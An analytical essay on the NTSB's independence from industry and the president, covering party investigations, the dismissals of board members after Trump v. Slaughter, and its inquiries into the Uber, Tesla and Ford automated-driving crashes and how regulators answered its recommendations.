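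Parties to an investigation check their group's factual report for accuracy but take no part in the analysis, and only the five board members determine probable cause, as NTSB's *What is the National Transportation Safety Board?* stresses. Members vote in public, and any member who disagrees with the result can publish a dissent, according to slides on the National Academies website. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 11* lets a majority of members discuss business in private, but not vote there.

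The line between facts and analysis is less secure than it sounds. An engineer who knows of an embarrassing test result can influence the analysis by not mentioning it. The board's main protection is that the parties usually have opposing interests. An airline will look for faults in the engine, the engine maker will look for faults in the airline's maintenance, and the pilots' union will resist any attempt to blame the crew. This protection is weaker if only one company understands the technology, or if all the parties would prefer the same answer.

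Vascik and colleagues argue that an investigator loses relevance with too little contact and credibility with too much. They describe the problem well but don't identify how much contact is right. Fielding and colleagues admire the same participation that critics think will corrupt the board.

### The critics

Salon (1999) complained that the people with the biggest potential liabilities were "helping determine the cause" of crashes. The complaint was unfair because the parties to an investigation have no say in the board's decision, though they supply much of the evidence for it. Defenders of the arrangement answered that everyone involved had a conflict of interest, which presumably gives each party a reason to watch the others.

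Hall had already asked RAND, a non-partisan research organisation, to examine the board's ability to investigate major accidents. The resulting study, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), found that the board lacked the expertise to investigate without the parties. In passages that Vascik and colleagues quote, it called the arrangement a "clear and present danger" to the integrity of investigations, because a company that might lose hundreds of millions of dollars could try to bias the result. Staff worked an average of 50 hours a week, and more than 60 during a major investigation. Many of the people RAND consulted thought the board's technical skills had seriously declined.

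These were warnings about what could happen, and the quoted passages contain no example of a company changing a finding. Lebow and colleagues recommended strengthening the party process rather than abolishing it. They also wanted the board to drop its one-line statements of probable cause, since modern airliners rarely crash because of a single error.

If acceptance of the board's recommendations depended closely on its reputation, criticism this severe might have lowered the acceptance rate. The cumulative rate fell slightly between 2000 and 2002, but this is weak evidence of a link at best. Many recipients may never have heard of the study, and disputed recommendations could have caused the fall.

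Industry can also influence the NTSB by lobbying its officials, even after the experts have finished their work. The Congressional Research Service (2007) described concerns that industry stakeholders were lobbying officials to influence the scope or language of the board's work. Public votes only partly address this, because much of the wording is settled before a meeting starts.

Vascik and colleagues go further and suggest that industry may have captured the board on one subject. They suspect that it blames pilots to avoid difficult questions about how crews interact with automation. They offer little evidence, and the board's June 2014 report on an Asiana Airlines jet that hit a sea wall at San Francisco, published only months before their draft, is a good counterexample. The board criticised the crew, but it also listed the complexity of the aircraft's automatic systems, and Boeing's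 inadequate description of them, as contributing factors. Their draft also repeats, without independent support, Rodney Stich's allegations that the board and its predecessor hid evidence to protect the regulator.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer whom Vascik and colleagues cite, makes a more serious technical criticism. She argues that traditional investigation methods no longer find the right causes of accidents in aircraft that depend on complex software. If she is right, even an honest investigator with no conflicts of interest could miss those causes, and the board would need the manufacturer's software engineers even more.

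### When the investigators stay at home

More recent criticism concerns the FAA's role as a party. *Fly By*, a 2024 InvestigateTV investigation by Featherston and Sterman, examined the board's aviation records for 2015 to 2023. The NTSB initially planned to send its own staff to about 14 percent of all cases. In an average year, it did not travel to at least 21.8 percent of fatal crashes and left the on-site work to the FAA or others.

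That average includes 2020, when the board cited the pandemic and stayed away from 77.3 percent of fatal crashes. If the figure is a simple average of the nine years, the share in the other eight averaged about 15 percent. Even at that rate, the board relied on outsiders to examine the sites of many fatal crashes, and they often came from the FAA, the agency Congress had separated it from.

The lawyer Steve Barnes and his niece died in one of the 2020 crashes, near Buffalo, New York. NTSB staff looked at the recovered wreckage about six weeks later. The board concluded that the pilot had lost control "for undetermined reasons", and Barnes's partner told the reporters that this was no help. Joe Sedor, a senior NTSB aviation official, replied that the board had lost no information by staying away. He said of such cases in general, "We do not delegate the investigation."

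Sedor may be right about the Buffalo crash, but outsiders can't check what a more experienced investigator would have noticed. John Goglia, a former board member, thinks the agency risks missing details and says it sometimes presses the "easy button" on probable cause. The FAA staff who stand in for NTSB investigators need only a basic accident course to start, whereas the NTSB wants its own investigators to have experience with complex cases.

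Limited staff is a reasonable defence for being selective about crashes, and the board says it gives priority to those likely to produce recommendations for the whole industry. It also lists likely media attention and the fame of the people aboard as considerations. That looks bad, though it makes some sense for an agency whose influence depends on public attention.

The board's Buffalo finding was a single line that left the main question unanswered. By contrast, its probable cause for the 2025 Washington collision covered several failings in how the FAA ran the airspace. Its investigations of major accidents have clearly moved away from the one-line causes that Lebow and colleagues disliked.

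### Punishing Boeing

Parties to an NTSB investigation sign an agreement to follow the board's rules, and the board can restrict or remove a party that breaks them. In 2014 it removed the cargo airline UPS and its pilots' union from a crash investigation for commenting publicly on the crash. Tesla lost its party status in another investigation in 2018.

The board can publicly criticize a company whose cooperation it needs, as it did with Boeing. After the door panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, investigators wanted to know who had worked on it at the factory. In March, Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, told senators that Boeing still hadn't supplied the names of the workers on its door team. Boeing provided them soon after her public complaint.

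On 25 June a Boeing executive gave reporters at the company's factory unreleased details of the investigation and discussed possible causes. Two days later the NTSB announced that Boeing had "blatantly violated" its rules, and Boeing apologised. The company kept its party status but lost access to the information investigators were gathering, as well as the right to question other participants at the August hearing. The board said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at the hearing and would tell the Justice Department about the disclosures.

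The board completed its investigation in June 2025 and found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Punishing Boeing hadn't prevented a finding highly embarrassing to the company. But the board did not expel Boeing from the investigation, presumably because it still needed the company's help. An executive who talks to reporters is also much easier to catch than an engineer who keeps quiet about a document.

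### Reopening a finding, and keeping it out of court

To keep people's trust, the board has to be able to correct its mistakes. Its rules let a party to an investigation, or anyone else with a direct interest, petition it to reconsider a finding or the probable cause. The petitioner has to produce new evidence or show that the finding was wrong. In 2013 a group that included former investigators asked the board to reopen the case of TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off New York in 1996. They argued that something outside the aircraft had caused the explosion. The board rejected the petition in 2014 and kept its finding that a fuel tank had exploded.

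The board can also revise a finding without a petition. In 1989 a cargo door opened on a United Airlines 747 after it left Honolulu, and nine passengers died. The board first blamed an improperly latched door. Salvage crews then recovered the door from the floor of the Pacific, and in 1992 the board published a new report that blamed a faulty switch or wiring. The correction probably helped the board's reputation more than it hurt it, because it showed that the board would revise an official conclusion when physical evidence contradicted it.

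Nobody outside the board can force it to make such a correction. The father of a pilot whose small plane crashed in Indiana in 2006 challenged the board's findings on the crash. In 2015 a federal appeals court refused to review them, reasoning that they had no legal consequences.

Section 1154(b) of Title 49 prohibits anyone from using the board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages. This leaves juries to decide who was at fault. It also protects investigations, since a company would have less reason to help write a factual record if the board's conclusion could then be read to a jury, and it saves investigators from spending time defending reports in court. Lawyers can still use the facts that investigators collected, and NTSB staff can testify about what they saw but not give their opinions.

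The protection is incomplete. Lebow and colleagues observed that courts and the media still treat the investigation as assigning blame, and a company deciding whether to settle a suit can read the probable cause finding. Companies therefore still have a motive to influence the finding, even though no jury will see it.

### The quarrel with a magazine

In November 2026 the NTSB publicly attacked an article in the New York Times Magazine by James Fallows, a journalist and private pilot. Daleo called the move atypical in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*. Fallows had written that flying remained "phenomenally safe" but that the foundations of that record might be cracking, and he criticised the Trump administration for failing to learn from accidents. The board said he had distorted what it told him and that the article "sensationalizes and politicizes tragedies".

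Two of the board's complaints were about facts. Fallows had listed the rule that new airline pilots need 1,500 hours of flying among the results of the board's recommendations, but the rule came from Congress. He had also written that the Black Hawk's crew flew near Washington without monitoring their traffic equipment, but investigators had found that the equipment's limitations prevented effective warnings. The board depends on accuracy, so it had good reason to correct both.

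The board's broader claim that flying is still very safe also has support. Daleo found that the FAA had recorded 10 of the most serious runway incidents so far in 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and 22 in 2023. The accident rate for all civil flying fell from about 6.6 per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 to 4.5 in 2024, though most of those accidents involve private aircraft, so the rate is weak evidence about airlines. But Fallows had already reported Homendy's view that air travel "remains astoundingly safe", so the board was rebutting a claim he hadn't made.

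The board then accused him of a "clear attempt to malign the President and his Administration" and said it appreciated the resources the administration had given it. No accident investigation could establish a journalist's motives. The White House had also dismissed two board members since the start of 2025, so some readers were bound to wonder whether the agency was protecting its accuracy or its relations with the president. Daleo's account contains no evidence that the White House asked for the statement. But the board tells every company in its investigations not to speculate in public, and it would have been wiser to stop after correcting the two errors.

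## How independent is the board from the government it criticises?

The board is part of the federal government, which it often blames for accidents. The president appoints both its members and the people who run the FAA and the Army. In 1974 Congress tried to protect the board by taking it out of the Department of Transportation and letting the president dismiss members only for specific faults. The board is still separate from the department, but its members have lost their protection from dismissal.

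### A door over Windsor

On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 had just left Detroit when its rear cargo door blew off over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold while the cabin above was still pressurised, and the difference pushed part of the cabin floor down onto the control cables. The crew landed at Detroit with damaged controls, and all 67 people aboard survived.

Investigators found that a baggage handler could force the door's outside handle shut when the latches had not fully closed. The door then looked locked from outside, and the warning light in the cockpit went out. Within a month the board made two recommendations to the FAA. It wanted a lock that nobody could close unless the latches were secure, and vents between the cabin and the hold so that air could escape without breaking the floor if a door still failed.

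The FAA could have issued an airworthiness directive, a public order that airlines must obey. Instead, its administrator, John Shaffer, and the head of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division made an informal deal, later called the "gentleman's agreement". The company would send airlines service bulletins asking them to modify the doors, but the bulletins had no legal force. The FAA told the board that the vents might not be feasible.

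On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. No air accident had killed so many before. McDonnell Douglas had delivered the aircraft about six months after the Windsor failure. The company had recorded an important change to the lock as complete, but nobody had made it.

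The board's two recommendations were good, even though it was still inside the Department of Transportation when it made them. A fully independent board would probably have made the same recommendations and received the same answer. The DC-10 case therefore supports making the FAA answer in public more than it supports moving the board out of the department. Congress did both in the 1974 law, which separated the board from the department and required the Secretary to answer its recommendations.

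### What Congress wrote

Critics also accused the Nixon administration of interfering with the board, including by placing a political appointee in its top staff job. The board had been formally independent since 1967, but it relied on the Department of Transportation for money and administrative support.

In the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, Congress reasoned that the board had to be free to reach conclusions critical of other agencies. No agency could do that properly, it wrote, unless it was "totally separate and independent" of them. This reasoning doesn't mention the president, but several safeguards in the board's governing law restrain him too. Because of the fixed terms, a new president can't expect to replace every member at once, and the party limit and the expertise requirement narrow his choice of replacements. The board sends its budget request to Congress and the White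 House at the same time, and no official may insist on approving it first. The law also lets the president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Only the limit on removal protects a member who has already annoyed the president, because without it the president could end the member's five-year term at any time.

Vascik and colleagues treat the board's autonomy as one of the signs of planned adaptation. Their 2014 summary of threats to the model listed undue influence from industry or the FAA, shortages of money and staff, and the growth of drones. It didn't include dismissals by the president, understandably, because the law then seemed to rule out dismissing a member without cause.

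### Two dismissals and a retirement

On 5 May 2025 the White House personnel office emailed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, to end his appointment immediately. The email gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. President Biden had appointed him, and his term was due to run until the end of 2026.

Brown sued in June, arguing that the president had broken the 1974 Act. In December he added a claim of racial discrimination. He told Fortune (2025) that the White House was dismissing Black commissioners across the government while leaving others in place. The administration's lawyers argued that the protection from removal was itself unconstitutional, so they did not need to show that Brown had done anything wrong.

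The Senate approved Brown's replacement, John DeLeeuw, by 50 votes to 45 in February 2026, along party lines (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026)). It had confirmed Brown by a voice vote, which senators normally use when nobody objects strongly. The close vote is weak evidence about DeLeeuw's ability. He is a Boeing 787 captain who had run safety at American Airlines and worked with the board's investigators for more than a decade (Ryan, *Senate Panel Advances DeLeeuw for NTSB Seat*). Jennifer Homendy, the chair, had welcomed his nomination. The expertise requirement seems to have survived the dispute, although DeLeeuw came from an airline that the board investigates.

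The White House dismissed a second member, Todd Inman, on 6 March 2026. Inman said he had received no reason. The White House then told reporters it had acted on reports that he drank on the job, harassed staff, misused government resources and missed at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied all of this and called his dismissal a "political hit job", according to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*.

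If true, the allegations might well have met the 1974 standard, since missing half the meetings sounds like neglect of duty. A protected member could have made the White House defend its reasons in court, but as it is, the public has only an accusation and a denial.

Inman is a Republican, which makes a simple partisan explanation for his firing unlikely. Biden appointed him to a Republican seat with strong support from Senator Ted Cruz. Former board member John Goglia says in FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington* that presidents don't dismiss members of their own party. The White House has also kept Homendy, a Democrat, as chair.

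The White House dismissed Inman while Congress was arguing over ADS-B In, the equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft. Eight days earlier, all the sitting members had signed the letter opposing the House's air safety bill. But the White House kept the other three, and President Trump made one of them, Michael Graham, vice chairman soon afterwards. Inman had also recently expressed doubts about whether ADS-B In was ready, so he would have been an unlikely person to punish for the board's campaign to require it.

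Graham's departure is harder to interpret. The Senate confirmed him in May 2026 for a term through the end of 2030, and he announced his retirement a little over three months later. He gave no reason for the timing, but he thanked the president for his confidence, and there is no sign that anyone forced him out. Brown, Inman and Graham were three of the board's five members at the start of 2025.

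### One vote from a standstill

Without Graham, the members Ryan listed in August are Homendy, Thomas Chapman and DeLeeuw. By law, the board needs a quorum of three members to use its powers. With only those three in office, one resignation or dismissal would stop the members from approving major reports and recommendations, although the staff could continue gathering evidence.

Chapman's term has expired, and DeLeeuw is serving the rest of Brown's term, which ends on 31 December 2026. Both may stay until their successors take office, so the board will not automatically lose its quorum at the new year.

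A quorum rule can protect an agency's independence, but it can also help a president who can dismiss members at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) uses the NTSB as an example, and suggests that the Senate gains some control because it can refuse to confirm nominees until an agency lacks a quorum and can't act. But a president could leave a three-member board without a quorum by removing one member and nominating nobody, and so stop it from publishing an embarrassing report.

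The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, lost its quorum in this way in 2025, when the president dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. There is no evidence that the White House wants to do the same to the NTSB. It nominated a replacement for Brown and sought a new term for Graham, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted the board to stop working.

### Trump v. Slaughter

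Brown's case depended on an exception from *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal because it considered their work partly judicial and partly legislative. Later judgments narrowed the exception to multi-member expert bodies that "do not wield substantial executive power". Brown's lawyers argued in a brief by Democracy Forward (2025) that the board was such a body.

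They had a good argument under that test, because the NTSB can't make an airline follow its recommendations. But on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court ruled six to three that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that if anything was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the court overruled it.

The majority reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, anyone who uses that power on his behalf must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them. It also relied on the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and on later practice. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the court did not fully define executive power, but it gave examples, such as writing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases within an agency and suing in the government's name.

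The NTSB's recommendations are unlike any of these. But its work on licence appeals looks very much like deciding cases within an agency, and its subpoenas and accident-notification rules bind private companies, so the board is hard to describe as purely advisory.

On 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Brown's lawsuit. She held that under *Slaughter* the board's members wielded executive power, so Congress could not protect them from removal. She also rejected his discrimination claim because she considered his removal neutral on its face, but she left him free to bring it again. She dismissed his related case against DeLeeuw too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse had recorded no appeal by mid-November.

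Friedrich is only one trial judge, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the NTSB, but an appeal would be difficult. The federal appeals court in Washington had already ruled against Wilcox, and on 19 October the Supreme Court declined to hear her case. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* takes this to mean that *Slaughter* clearly covers the labour board. That slightly overstates it, because declining a case doesn't endorse the lower court's decision, but the appeals court's ruling stands. Brown would have to show that the NTSB has much less executive power than the labour board, and his term will probably end before he could return to work.

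### Who should be able to dismiss an investigator?

The case for presidential control is about accountability. In a passage quoted by Texas Standard, Roberts wrote that the president's power to remove officials keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". Because voters can't remove a board member who does the job badly, the argument relies on their power to vote out a president who tolerates it.

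This argument has some force for the NTSB. Its findings can badly damage a company, and a federal appeals court has refused to review them. Members also make choices that involve policy, such as which car crashes to investigate and whether to campaign for expensive equipment. If a member really did harass staff and miss meetings, the agency would benefit from the president being able to act without years of litigation.

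But the accountability argument works best for officials who carry out a president's policies. A new president may reasonably want a different approach to fining airlines, for example. The argument applies less well to the board when it establishes facts that don't depend on who is president, such as whether the latches on a cargo door were closed.

The board also has an unusual problem in that it answers to the same president as the agencies it judges. If the FAA keeps a dangerous route open, the president who oversees the FAA administrator can also dismiss the investigators, and may have a political interest in a mild report. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation because of this kind of conflict, but under *Slaughter* the same conflict exists between the board and the president.

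Justice Sotomayor argued in a dissent, which two other justices joined, that the historical record was much more mixed than the majority claimed, and that the ruling upset practice going back to the first modern independent agency in 1887. Her argument did not depend on the special position of investigators. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. On the same day, the court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". The NTSB could hardly claim such a tradition, since it opened in 1967.

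Roberts accepted that some offices Congress creates may have no executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). Congress might therefore try to restore the board's protection by moving licence appeals to another body and removing the board's subpoena power. It isn't clear that the courts would accept this. It would also be a bad trade, because without subpoenas the board would have to rely on whatever evidence companies chose to provide.

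The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways for Congress to limit a president's influence, such as requiring more than a simple majority for an agency to act. If a full board were split three to two between the parties and four votes were required, every report would need at least one vote from the minority party. The rule would also let two members block a finding, and a board with only three members couldn't approve anything.

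*Slaughter* left open whether the court's reasoning applies to the civil service rules that limit the government's power to dismiss the board's career investigators. The Congressional Research Service thinks the reasoning may eventually affect those rules. That could matter more to investigations than the dismissal of members, because a president who could dismiss an investigator-in-charge could influence a report long before the members saw it.

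### Have the findings changed?

There is no evidence that political pressure has changed any of the board's findings since the White House dismissed Brown, its vice chairman. The clearest test so far is the Washington collision, for which the board publicly faulted both the FAA and the Army in January 2026, eight months after the dismissal. The board continued to criticise the FAA after Inman's dismissal and the *Slaughter* ruling, and in September it rated a third of the agency's responses unacceptable.

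This is good evidence that the board is still willing to criticise federal agencies, but weaker evidence that it would criticise the current administration. The collision happened nine days after President Trump took office, and the worst of the FAA's failures, such as its neglect of the helicopter routes, dated back years. The board could therefore blame the agencies severely without criticising any of the administration's decisions.

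Accidents from later in the president's term will be a better test. The board is still investigating the crash of a UPS cargo aircraft at Louisville in November 2025. Daleo also mentions an aircraft that overran a runway at Miami in September 2026. If the evidence in such a case pointed to a recent decision about FAA staffing or inspections, readers could see whether the final report addressed it. On the board's usual timetable, the Louisville report is due by about May 2027.

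The public docket would help with that comparison, because an outsider could notice if the factual reports documented a shortage of inspectors and the board left it out of the probable cause. A dissenting member could also publish an objection.

Neither check would reveal a question that investigators had decided not to ask. A member who fears dismissal might choose milder words or leave out a recommendation, and no document would record the reason. The most visible sign of deference so far is a November 2026 press release in which the board defended the president against a magazine article, but it contained no finding about an accident.

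## What has the board achieved with automated cars?

The board has gained most of its direct experience with machine learning from automated cars, whose developers train the software on examples to recognise cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Its investigations of these cars also test Nancy Leveson's criticism that traditional investigation methods can't cope with complex software. The board has investigated fatal crashes of cars running systems built by Uber, Tesla and Ford, and in 2026 it began to investigate Waymo's driverless taxis. It has explained the fatal crashes well, but has had much less success in getting federal rules adopted in response.

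### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

Just before 10 p.m., Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo driving itself with Uber's experimental system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. One Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong.

For the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators used the car's data to reconstruct its last seconds:

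| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
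| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path, so the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and based its next prediction mainly on the new label. For example, it normally predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Uber's engineers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

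A rough estimate from the board's figures suggests that the car still had room to stop 2.5 seconds before impact. It was nearly 160 feet away and needed about 140 feet to stop when braking within the software's own limits. At that point, the software was predicting that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane.

Once the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator could use that second to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber had programmed the software to brake hard after the delay only if that could prevent the collision completely, not to make an unavoidable impact less severe. By then hard braking couldn't prevent the collision, so the car began to slow gently instead.

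The Volvo had its own automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Volvo and Uber said that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and that the car had no way to resolve conflicting braking commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

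### What a crash report would have left out

An ordinary crash report would probably have recorded, correctly, that a pedestrian was crossing illegally at night and the driver was looking at her phone. Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood, and the operator was streaming a television show. The operator told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's control tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, and for about five of the last six seconds.

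The board also asked why Uber had relied so heavily on one person's attention. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. She had driven the same route 73 times with the system on, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months before the crash. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The board called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

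Even so, the board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The probable cause doesn't mention the discarded tracking data or the delay in braking, so a journalist who quoted only that paragraph would leave out the most useful findings.

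The board justified this emphasis by arguing that an experimental system is bound to fail sometimes, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. But the operator was the main safeguard, and Uber had given her a job that people do badly. In a later report, the board cited decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. The company's decisions therefore deserved at least as much prominence as her phone use.

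Uber made changes before the final report came out. It put a second operator back in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's braking on. It also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to brake hard even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. Uber told the board that, by its own estimate, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Because these changes came before the board had made any recommendations, they are better evidence of the effect of a death and an open investigation than of the effect of recommendations.

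The board then made six recommendations. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system and Arizona to have experts review companies' plans before allowing tests. It also asked an association of state motor vehicle officials to encourage other states to do the same as Arizona.

The remaining two went to NHTSA, the car-safety regulator. Companies could submit safety self-assessments to NHTSA voluntarily, and the board wanted NHTSA to require them for tests on public roads and to evaluate those it received. The NTSB (2019) sent its request on 11 December, and NHTSA (2020) answered on 6 March, within the 90 days the board had asked for.

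### Tesla doesn't answer

Tesla's Autopilot is partial automation. It steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot judged whether drivers were paying attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

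In March 2018 another Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. In both cases the board listed the driver's overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause.

After the Williston crash, the board had asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to prevent these systems from running in conditions they weren't designed for, and to find a better way of checking drivers' attention than measuring the force on the wheel. At the board's February 2020 meeting on the Mountain View crash, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the other five carmakers had replied but that Tesla had not formally responded in 881 days.

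Tesla had no legal duty to reply, and by staying silent it risked only a bad grade and some publicity. In March 2026 the board still rated one of the six carmakers "unacceptable" on driver monitoring and the other five "acceptable". It didn't name the carmaker it rated "unacceptable", but it was most likely Tesla.

The board had also removed Tesla as a party to the Mountain View investigation in April 2018, after the company released information about the crash without approval. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The board completed its report anyway, but without the usual cooperation of the engineers who knew Autopilot best. Removal may matter little to a company that places little value on the board's approval.

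### Ford, and the data that nobody recorded

Ford's BlueCruise is also partial automation, but on approved highways it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Three people in the other cars died. The board found no sign that either the drivers or the Fords had braked.

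BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera and triggers an alert if the driver looks away for five seconds. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver glanced at the road three times, for one second in total. Each glance reset the timer, so the software still classified him as attentive.

The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been holding her phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same model of car with a phone in that position. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

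They also learned that, above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control doesn't slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design because it worried that cars would brake for signs and bridges, but the owner's manual didn't specifically tell drivers about the limitation. Uber had delayed emergency braking for much the same reason. An investigator who sees crashes from several companies can notice a shared trade-off like this more easily than someone inside any one of them.

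These investigations partly answer Leveson's criticism. In each case the board traced the crash to design decisions and how people responded to them, rather than looking for a broken part. But it could do this only because the companies gave it data and helped it read the data.

Ford learned about the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators contacted the company. The board said that without Ford's support neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. Ford itself had to get a special tool from a supplier to read the driver-monitoring camera's data.

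Even with Ford's help, the crash data had gaps. In San Antonio the main BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, and investigators couldn't determine why. In Philadelphia the module kept only two seconds of data from before the impact. Neither car recorded whether a feature that adjusts speed to the posted limit was on. The board can subpoena a company's data, but it can't obtain data the car never recorded.

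### What NHTSA did with the recommendations

In 2017, after the Williston crash, the board asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that automated cars should record, and asked NHTSA to make sure new cars recorded them. By 2020 neither had taken suitable action, and the board rated both responses unacceptable. In 2024 NHTSA planned a first step towards adding automation data to its rules on crash recorders, but it dropped the plan in 2025.

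The European Union has required new car models since 2022, and all new cars since 2024, to have recorders that capture the state of all safety systems. Its rule covers the features that make up partial automation, though it doesn't explicitly mention partial automation. The technology was therefore already available when NHTSA abandoned its plan.

NHTSA did more about crash reporting. In 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes in which partial automation had been on within the 30 seconds before impact. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian. The order was still in force in March 2026. It met much of another request the board had made in 2017, but the order doesn't require carmakers to report how many miles their customers drive with automation on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports.

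The reports also depend on whether a company finds out about a crash. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford had reported about 35. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, which is how it learned of 83 percent of its cases. Ford's system didn't transmit whether an airbag had gone off. The difference in counts therefore doesn't show that Teslas are more dangerous. The board concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, which makes it a poor basis for comparing carmakers.

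NHTSA can also use its power over safety defects, which the board doesn't have. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. Crashes continued, and the following April NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. The recall covered much of what the board had wanted from Tesla, but it came from a regulator with the power to require it.

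On 31 March 2026 the board published its report on the Ford crashes, graded several older recommendations and made six new ones:

| Recommendation | Recipient | Request | Grade at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | Department of Transportation | Define the data that automated cars should record | Closed: unacceptable, superseded |
| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Use that definition for new cars | Closed: unacceptable, superseded |
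| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Require reports of crashes and miles driven | Closed: unacceptable, superseded |
| H-17-42 | Six carmakers | Check drivers' attention more effectively | Open: acceptable for five, unacceptable for one |
| H-20-2 | NHTSA | Examine Autopilot and have any defects corrected | Open: acceptable |
| H-20-3 | NHTSA | Help develop standards for driver monitoring | Closed: acceptable, superseded |
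| H-20-4 | NHTSA | Require monitoring that meets those standards | Closed: acceptable, superseded |
| H-20-7 | SAE International, which writes vehicle standards | Help develop the same standards | Closed: unacceptable, no response |
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation | Open: await response |
| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require cars to notify the maker of reportable crashes | Open: await response |
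| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require cars to record automation data | Open: unacceptable |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require better driver monitoring | Open: await response |
| H-26-5 and H-26-6 | Ford | Improve driver monitoring; keep automatic braking on and limit speeding | Open: await response |

The board gave H-26-3 an unacceptable grade on the day it was issued, because the recommendation replaced three earlier ones that NHTSA and the department had neglected for almost nine years.

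But the board judged NHTSA generously on driver monitoring. It had recommended that NHTSA develop a standard and then require carmakers to meet it. By March 2026 NHTSA had done research but made no regulatory progress. The board still closed both recommendations as acceptable, citing that research. It also described the need for American driver-monitoring standards as urgent.

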